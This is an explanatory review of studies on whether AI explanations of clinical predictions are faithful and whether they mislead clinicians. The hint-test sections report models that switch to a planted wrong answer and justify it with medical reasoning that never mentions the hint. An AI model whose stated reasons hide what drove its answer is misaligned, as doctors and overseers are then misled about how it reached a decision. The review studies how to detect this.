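Researchers can test an explanation method without removing text by applying it to a model whose workings they already know. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained a logistic regression to predict death from MIMIC-III admission notes. Such a model adds up a fixed weight for each word, so its true reasons are easy to list. For one patient, SHAP's top words matched the true list except that they left out the placeholder for numbers and included "coumadin", a blood thinner. LIME's list shared only two words with the true list, "intubated" and the stem "unrespons". This check is easy to run on real clinical text, but the example covers only one patient, and a model that only adds is the easiest kind to explain, so SHAP's success may not carry over to a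 transformer.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on data containing a known shortcut. They inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and online comments, set the labels according to those tokens, and added the altered texts to the original training data, making it 20% larger. Then they checked that the trained models used the shortcut. On new texts with inserted tokens, accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50%, the same as guessing, for models that had never seen the shortcut. A faithful explanation method should therefore rank the inserted tokens at the top.

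They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, a token affects the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for IMDB film reviews, using BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older type of network).

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
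|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × word vector | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The size of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, was clearly the best for BERT but missed about half of the planted tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but only 59% in BERT. A method that passes an easy test on one model can fail a slightly harder test, or the same test on a different model.

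Settings mattered nearly as much as the method. Integrated gradients scored 0.99 for single tokens in BERT with a blank token as the neutral baseline, which is the setting used in the table, but only 0.59 with a vector of zeros. LIME found 44% of the ordered pairs in BERT when it made 100 altered copies of each review and 70% when it made 1,000. Hospital notes are often longer than film reviews, so they may need even more copies. Readers therefore need to know the settings as well as the method to judge a study's highlights.

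Knowing the right answer in advance requires an artificial model. Bastings and colleagues had to train new networks on altered data, and they report results from a single training run of each. Madsen and colleagues object that if faithfulness depends on the model and the task, as these results suggest, a method's success on a planted shortcut doesn't show that the method is faithful to the original model.

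A hospital could still add a made-up token to its own notes and rule out explanation methods that fail to find it. A real shortcut would be harder to find. Staff can record a chaplain's visit in many ways, often near other words about dying, so a method that reliably finds one invented token might still miss the visit.

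## Whether the written reasons of language models reflect what drives their answers

A language model that estimates a patient's risk of death might write, "The high lactate and the need for a ventilator suggest septic shock, so the risk is high." Unlike highlights, this explanation has no word scores to show an evaluator which words to remove in a test. It rephrases the note, may add a diagnosis that the note doesn't contain, and doesn't show how much either finding affected the estimate. An evaluator first has to turn it into a claim that an experiment can check, such as "without the lactate value, the estimated risk would be lower".

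*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons for doubting models' explanations of their own answers. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence about whether an explanation is faithful.

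### Removing a cited fact

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quote from the question. The researchers blanked out one quote at a time, asked the question again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

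| Result | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the full questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Cited steps whose removal changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that made a right answer wrong ("damage") | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that made a wrong answer right ("rescue") | 31% | 14% | 22% |

Only about one cited step in ten was necessary for the answer, but the models may still have used the others. In one of the paper's examples, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that bacterial infections had put him in hospital several times, and the silver hair also points to the same diagnosis. A model could have used the infections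 and still given the same answer without that phrase. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on influence, and that the blanks themselves may affect the answers.

They also note that rescue was more common than damage, and take this as a sign that many of the reasons were rationalisations. This argument is weak. The rescue rates are based only on the questions each model first got wrong, which numbered just eight for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. Only ChatGPT had a statistically clear difference between the two rates. A model may also correct a wrong answer on a second attempt with nothing removed, and the researchers don't report how often that happened. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the removals lowered Claude's accuracy, which fell by one percentage point according to the text but by eight according to the table.

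### Why correct answers can seem less faithful

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. The causal faithfulness score, the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer, averaged 23.3%. The study also measures how similar the wording of a model's reasoning is across ten runs of the same question, and whether the answer stays the same across three rephrasings.

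The most striking result is that correct answers had lower causal faithfulness scores than wrong ones, at 0.21 against 0.40.

| Model | Agreement of answers across ten runs | Causal faithfulness, correct answers | Causal faithfulness, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
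| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The paper suggests that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible medical reasons. A simpler explanation is that models probably get more questions wrong when they are close to choosing another option, when almost any edit can change their answer. The study's data fit this explanation, because the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its causal faithfulness score tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.47).

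About 9% of MiniMax's answers differed from its usual one even when nothing had been removed, and its overall causal faithfulness score was only 0.13. If the removal runs used the same settings, this ordinary variation could account for much of that score. A fairer test would subtract the rate at which answers change when nothing is removed.

In the study's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the jaw and palate findings did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did. The researchers also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal concepts. Both are conclusions the model drew and do not appear in the printed case description, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. One of the three rephrased versions of the question also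 changed the answer, although it kept the clinical facts.

Causal faithfulness varied by type of concept. Removing a cited symptom changed the answer in 19.2% of cases, compared with 21.2% for pathology, 26.1% for diagnostic concepts, 31.1% for treatments and 31.8% for anatomy. The paper advises clinicians to take extra care with explanations that rely on symptoms. However, the symptom figure comes from only 156 concepts and the anatomy figure from only 170, and simple rules had sorted these concepts into types. Exam questions also tend to list several symptoms of the same disease, so removing one can often leave the answer unchanged.

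The paper also warns against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. But a single model's lists from repeated runs overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so some of the mismatch between models may come from naming the same findings in different words.

### Changing the reasons themselves

Evaluators can also alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that corrupting the reasoning of 14 models left their accuracy on four medical benchmarks essentially unchanged. The models also did no better when asked to reason first than when asked for the answer directly. They therefore mostly did not need the written reasoning to answer these questions. The original reasoning could still have described what a model used,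 because a model that can still read the question can work out the answer again from the facts given there.

The same study made clinically meaningful edits to the questions. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the destructive edits behind this figure, so keeping it was usually reasonable. But if an edit removes a patient's fever, the explanation shouldn't read as though nothing had changed, even when the answer is still defensible.

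In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) rewrote explanations to support the opposite answer and checked whether the model switched to it. They combined this with two other tests into a faithfulness score and calculated a separate plausibility score. On questions about treating pain, the medical model BioMistral scored 0.77 for plausibility and 0.24 for faithfulness. These scores don't quite show that an explanation can be convincing and unfaithful, because the plausibility score averages correctness (0.54 for BioMistral) with consistency (0.99). All six models scored nearly 1 for consistency, including some that often gave irrelevant responses.

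One test in the faithfulness score rewards a habit of declining to answer as well as real dependence on keywords. It removes keywords that the model had identified as important and gives credit only if the model then answers "unknown". Meditron, another medical model, scored 0.59 on this test, partly because it tended to give that answer by default. BioMistral scored 0.07. All six models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and far better ones now exist.

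### Inserting a hint and looking for it in the reasons

Evaluators can also plant a known cause in the input, as Bastings and colleagues did with made-up tokens. To test written reasons, an evaluator can ask the model a question, then ask it again with a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". If the model changes its answer to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

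Afolabi and colleagues did this with the same 100 questions and three models.

| Result with a wrong hint | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with the wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Mentioned the hint in the reasons | 0% | 51% | 0% |

These results are the clearest evidence in the study that written reasons can leave out a decisive influence. ChatGPT and Gemini chose the wrong answer in most cases and justified it with medical arguments that didn't mention the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not they mentioned it.

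The researchers searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler acknowledgements, though manual spot checks found no errors. None of the models mentioned correct hints, but this matters less because the models already answered most questions correctly without them, and correct hints changed only 9 to 14 answers.

In a hospital, the hint could be an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis at the top of the note. A model might copy that diagnosis but cite the patient's cough and fever as its reasons, and a second doctor would mistake the answer for an independent opinion.

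In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues added hints to 1,804 questions from textbooks and exams. They used seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and a reminder of the model's own previous answer. Each kind of hint pointed to one answer option in one version of a question and to a different option in another, which gave 14 hinted versions of every question. They tested seven models, all since overtaken by newer ones. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgements.

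A safety score combined each model's resistance to hints with its acknowledgement of them, and was plotted against accuracy without hints. No model got above the diagonal line where the two are balanced. QwQ-32B, an open model, came closest. A model can be near the line even if its safety and accuracy are both low.

The formula for acknowledgement, as printed, is also flawed because it divides the number of acknowledged switches by the number of hinted questions rather than by the number of switches. Suppose a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 hinted questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases. The formula gives 5%, but the model acknowledged the hint in 25% of its switches. A model that never followed a hint would score zero, even though it had no switches to acknowledge.

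A hint test can reveal something about a model's written reasons only if the hint changes its answers. Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether models would favour option B after seeing three worked examples in which B was always correct. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, so there was no hidden influence for them to mention or leave out in their reasons.

The paper's last experiment asked five physicians and ten members of the public to rate the models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, potential harm and similar qualities. These ratings measure the quality of the replies, although the abstract describes them as an assessment of explanation faithfulness. The prompt asked for a concise answer, not an account of how the model reached it. ChatGPT got the best ratings for accuracy and completeness, although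 it had never mentioned a wrong hint. The physicians agreed only moderately with one another.

### Predicting what a model will do in a similar case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests will stop working as models learn to resist hints. They propose testing whether an explanation helps predict how the model will answer a similar case, as a faithful explanation should. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model. It is forward simulation with other language models, instead of people, making the predictions.

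In one example, a model reads a short description of a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. It predicts whether he has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick another record from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as age. A second model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first model's answer for the first patient. It guesses the first model's answer for the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers compare both guesses with what the first model actually answers, and calculate

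normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing 35% of their errors. This share is the normalised gain. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Averaged over the models, the gain was highest for diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas about car accidents, at 6%.

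Mayne and colleagues then checked whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much. They replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
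| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers. But the table also shows that roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when a different model wrote the explanation, so most of the gain doesn't require special access to the model's workings. One possible reason is that models with similar training use similar criteria, so one model's explanation could be partly accurate for another.

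Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. The study doesn't show how much a doctor would gain.

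Explanations could also mislead. For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. This count seems to include pairs they would have got wrong without the explanation, so it may overstate the harm. For breast cancer, such failures were 1.8 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

### How both findings can be true

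A model's stated reasons can fail a removal test and still help to predict its behaviour. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease whenever a patient has at least two of three findings. For a patient with all three, its explanation lists all three. Removing any one leaves two, so the answer doesn't change and the explanation scores zero. But the explanation is accurate and would help an observer predict a different answer for a patient with only one of the findings.

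The two kinds of study also used different material. MedQA questions contain many overlapping clues to a single correct answer, so a model can easily reach the same answer without one of them. Mayne and colleagues used records with few features and relatively little repetition, so changing one or two features can affect the answer more.

The positive result also doesn't rule out serious omissions. Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors were wrong in about 18% of cases. An explanation can correctly name the medical findings that a model usually relies on but leave out the hint that decided a particular case. Mayne and colleagues added no hints, and they say it is unknown whether their result would hold for models with a reason to hide their reasoning. Developers can therefore use written reasons to choose which facts to test, but a factor that the model didn't mention may still have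 influenced its answer.

### Whether prompts and training make reasons more faithful

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used a method from *Walk the Talk?* that avoids some problems of simple removal. They changed or removed one concept at a time, such as a symptom, and measured how much this shifted the model's answers over 25 runs. A language model judged how important each concept appeared to be in the explanation. The faithfulness score is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between this apparent importance and the measured shift. Repeated runs let the method detect a concept that makes an answer less likely without overturning it.

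The experiments varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, how the prompt asked for reasons, and whether the model was instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. The table shows some of the results on MedQA.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the answer, no worked examples | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Reasons before the answer, ten worked examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
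| Answer first, reasons afterwards | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| No worked examples, no instruction tuning | not tested | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The medical results reported by McMillan and colleagues don't support their conclusion that prompting strongly affects faithfulness, or their recommendation to treat prompting as a safety control. Each score comes from only 20 questions, and only two of the 18 combinations of model and prompt had a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. Asking for the answer first produced the lowest score for GPT-4.1-mini but the highest for the small Llama model, so the results offer hospitals no clear advice on prompting.

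Instruction tuning raised the scores of both Llama models, but the intervals for these gains also included zero. The researchers add that tuned models write shorter and clearer explanations, which may be easier for the judging model to score. The least accurate model, Llama 3 8B, had the highest score in most set-ups. As in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, this could be because a confident model's answers hardly change whatever the researchers alter, leaving few changes for its stated reasons to match.

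### Checking claims against real patient records

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) gave language models much more information about the prediction than GPT-4 had in Hou and Wang's study. A separate model estimated whether patients with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The language models received its estimate, the SHAP-style score for each type of test, and some of the patient's measurements, then wrote a short report for a doctor.

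Real patients often lack some tests, so the study examined what the reports said about missing tests. Kamalov started with 307 people who had complete records and hid up to four types of result: MRI brain scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. If a report claimed that a missing PET scan wouldn't change the estimate, Kamalov could check this by restoring the real result and rerunning the model. The claim counted as false if the estimated risk changed by at least 10 percentage points. Four language models wrote 51,200 reports in total about 40 of these patients.

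Three small open models mentioned missing tests 88% of the time when the prompt pointed them out and 48% when it didn't. Naming the missing tests didn't improve claims about what those tests would add, and only 27% to 41% of these claims were correct without further checking. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, got 6% to 17% right when it wrote free prose and 82% when it filled in a template.

Kamalov then added a step in which a program checked each claim against the model and returned false ones for correction. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude. The program had told Claude which claims were wrong, so its score doesn't show that it had learned how the dementia model worked. But developers can make such statements reliable by running the experiment first and reporting the result. For a model that reads notes, they could run a removal test and report what it found.

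The checking program missed most errors about whether a finding raised or lowered the risk. A language model reviewed 50 reports by the open models and found such an error, or a wrong fact about the patient, in 27 of them. A physician confirmed its findings. The program had caught none of these errors. A larger check found that 86% to 88% of the open models' claims about the direction of risk were correct, compared with at least 99.9% for Claude.

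A report that repeats the scores correctly can also mislead if the scores are poor. The dementia model's scores gave 12% to 23% of the total credit to tests that the patient hadn't had. The open models were more likely to cite these missing tests as evidence when more of the credit went to them.

### Old models and the lack of tests on hospital notes

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3 are older still. Newer models may resist blunt hints better. The low rates in removal tests may change less, because they are partly due to repeated clues in the questions.

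A bigger gap is that these studies used exam questions, short case descriptions, research abstracts and tables instead of hospital notes. Kamalov's patient records were real, but they contained only test results and measurements. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* lists the lack of real clinical notes as a limitation.

Because notes repeat findings, an evaluator running a removal test would have to remove every mention of a cited fact, including paraphrases, and compare the model's answer with those from repeated runs on the unaltered note. Hint tests would be easier to make realistic because notes already contain other doctors' opinions. An evaluator could change one recorded diagnosis and check whether the model's answer changes to match it and whether its reasons mention it.

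## Whether convincing explanations mislead clinicians

A doctor who reads a model's convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis might catch the mistake or repeat it. Researchers have tested this by giving people a mix of right and wrong predictions, with different explanations or none, and counting the errors. The largest of these experiments used medical images and another used tables of patient data, so their results may not fully apply to highlighted clinical notes.

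### When the explanation shows the model's fault

In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Participants read a short account of each patient, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged two cases without help, then six with a model's ratings. For three of the six, the ratings came from models deliberately trained to be biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

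About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. Without any model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard ones did good, and the heatmaps barely reduced that harm. Showing a heatmap beside a biased rating had an estimated benefit of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial's results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from heatmaps, but not with heatmaps fully offsetting the harm.

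This is a reason to doubt that faithful explanations will protect patients, because these heatmaps did point at the fault. For the model biased by age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and isn't a sign of pneumonia. But a doctor can't tell from a coloured patch over a bone that the model has worked out the patient's age. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. They would recognise the words "chaplain visited" as a bad reason much more easily, so highlights on a note might do better than these heatmaps did.

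### Fluent text beside wrong advice

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heatmaps with written explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different model, but the same model made every suggestion, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right on 70% of them.

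Across all the images, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, people with a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. The text seems to have made them more likely to agree with the suggestion, whether or not it was right. This helped them when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, and they were then 6.6 points more accurate than people with a heatmap.

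Three radiologists had scored every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. Explanations with high scores could still mislead readers. When the model's suggestion was wrong, people who read a comparatively accurate written explanation were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the suggestion than people who saw no explanation. In one example, the model wrongly suggested that an X-ray showed bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly.

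Explanations helped when good ones accompanied correct suggestions and poor ones accompanied incorrect suggestions. In those cases, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a similar system, in which highlights alert users to errors without being faithful to the model. Kayser and colleagues state that their correctness scores do not measure faithfulness.

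A larger study found the same pattern in members of the public. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without a model that was right on ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays, and the table shows how much the model changed accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

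| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations gave the best results overall but the worst when the model was wrong, in both cases because people followed the model more. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, if people would respond in the same way to a less accurate model, written explanations raise average accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time.

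So an explanation can improve average accuracy without helping readers tell right predictions from wrong ones, just by persuading them to follow a model that is more accurate than they are. In this study, the model was right 83% of the time and unaided participants were right 70% of the time. Persuasive explanations will score well in a trial that reports only average accuracy, but the result could reverse if the model were less accurate.

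Persuasion is the likely explanation, given how Xu and colleagues produced the text. They gave the skin model's prediction to a separate language model, GPT-4V, which wrote reasons for it, much as GPT-4 did in Hou and Wang's survey. When the skin model called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited signs that were faint or only partly present. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

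### Whether medical training protects readers

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of many skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. On their own, they put the correct disease first 11.5% of the time. The model raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy under any display. The researchers conclude that physicians resist bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall.

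The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A physician whose first diagnosis is wrong scores zero on that case whether they ignore the model or switch to a different wrong diagnosis it suggests. Distinguishing these outcomes would require counting how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts physicians as deferential if they answered correctly only when the model was correct. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those cases would get all of them wrong about three times in four, and could then be counted as deferential.

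Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students to compare people with different amounts of training. A larger share of students than physicians counted as deferential. That fits the idea that experience protects people, but knowing less dermatology would also make students more likely to get the label.

When physicians see the model's answer may also matter. The share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw the answer with a written explanation before forming their own view than when they answered first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the difference is a reason for caution but doesn't prove harm.

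*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone, gaining 25.8 points compared with 17.7 with a written explanation, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small. One clear advantage of written explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much better with them (a correlation of 0.49) than with no help from the model (0.08).

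Explanations can also help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, with accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles weighted equally. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence.

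### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with about 55 words of text and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case. A control group worked alone, and three other groups each saw one kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

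Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Those who saw only the diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate than the control group, and those who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped the radiologists spot GPT-4's errors.

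However, GPT-4's step-by-step output was also more accurate, reaching the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists scored 94.0% with it and 95.8% with the list. The researchers note that this restriction also removes the cases where the help made the most difference, so the result doesn't prove that the format has no effect.

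The next table gives more direct evidence of whether the reasoning exposed errors. It shows the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
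| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning repeated 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who got little or no explanation. The reasoning therefore did not noticeably help radiologists reject wrong answers. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors than when it didn't, so they either missed the errors or weren't bothered by them.

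The list of five looks much worse, but the formats are hard to compare because GPT-4 went wrong on different cases in each, and some of the matches must come from radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model would be wrong less often, but that wouldn't show whether doctors would catch its remaining errors.

These results complicate a recent argument against showing people a model's reasoning at all. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text laid out in steps ("first I identify the relevant variables") makes a system look like something that thinks. In their view, this makes deference possible but doesn't cause it alone, since people don't defer to every thinking being they meet. People defer if they also believe the system knows more than they do.

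Experience would normally correct such a belief. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine whose estimated finishing time is wrong. Its owner sees the error at the end of each wash and learns to discount the estimate, but people rarely check a chatbot's answers. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers may let models reason in steps to improve accuracy, but that asking a model to give its users reasons should be "actively discouraged".

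The paper reports no new experiment. Its argument fits the public's response to written explanations of moles well, but not the response of radiologists, who were no more likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning. On this evidence, a ban on showing reasons to specialists would be hard to justify, but the case for caution with patients and inexperienced staff is much stronger.

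### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

In all of these experiments, people saw explanations that a real method had produced. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave clinicians false explanations. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, using tables of data such as earlier doses, blood glucose readings and kidney function. Each explanation lists the ten items that contributed most and how much each one raised or lowered the dose.

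In the main part of the study, eight clinicians, four of them with one to three years of experience, chose doses for 40 cases. Each clinician chose alone, then with the model's recommendation, and then with the recommendation and its explanation, at least a week apart. The average distance from the dose that three specialists had agreed on fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop, when explanations were added, wasn't statistically significant. Confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. Everyone went through the stages in the same order with the same cases, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

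He and colleagues then tested whether clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations or merely to the presence of one. For ten cases, they shuffled the items and the amounts. For example, a real explanation might show high blood glucose raising the dose by 2 units and poor kidney function lowering it by 1. After shuffling, it might show the glucose lowering the dose by 1 unit and the poor kidney function raising it by 2, which makes no medical sense. Experts checked that no item in the shuffled lists described a plausible situation, even a rare one. The clinicians saw the shuffled list beside the model's usual recommendation, and nobody told them the list was false.

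The benefit of having an explanation shrank and in some cases turned into harm, most of all for the junior clinicians. Because the comparison was with a sham explanation rather than none, this suggests that the clinicians read the content and that it affected what they did.

This doesn't show that the clinicians could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Shuffling made the lists both unfaithful and medically absurd, and a clinician can notice absurdity without knowing anything about the model. They might not have noticed a list that was unfaithful but medically sensible.

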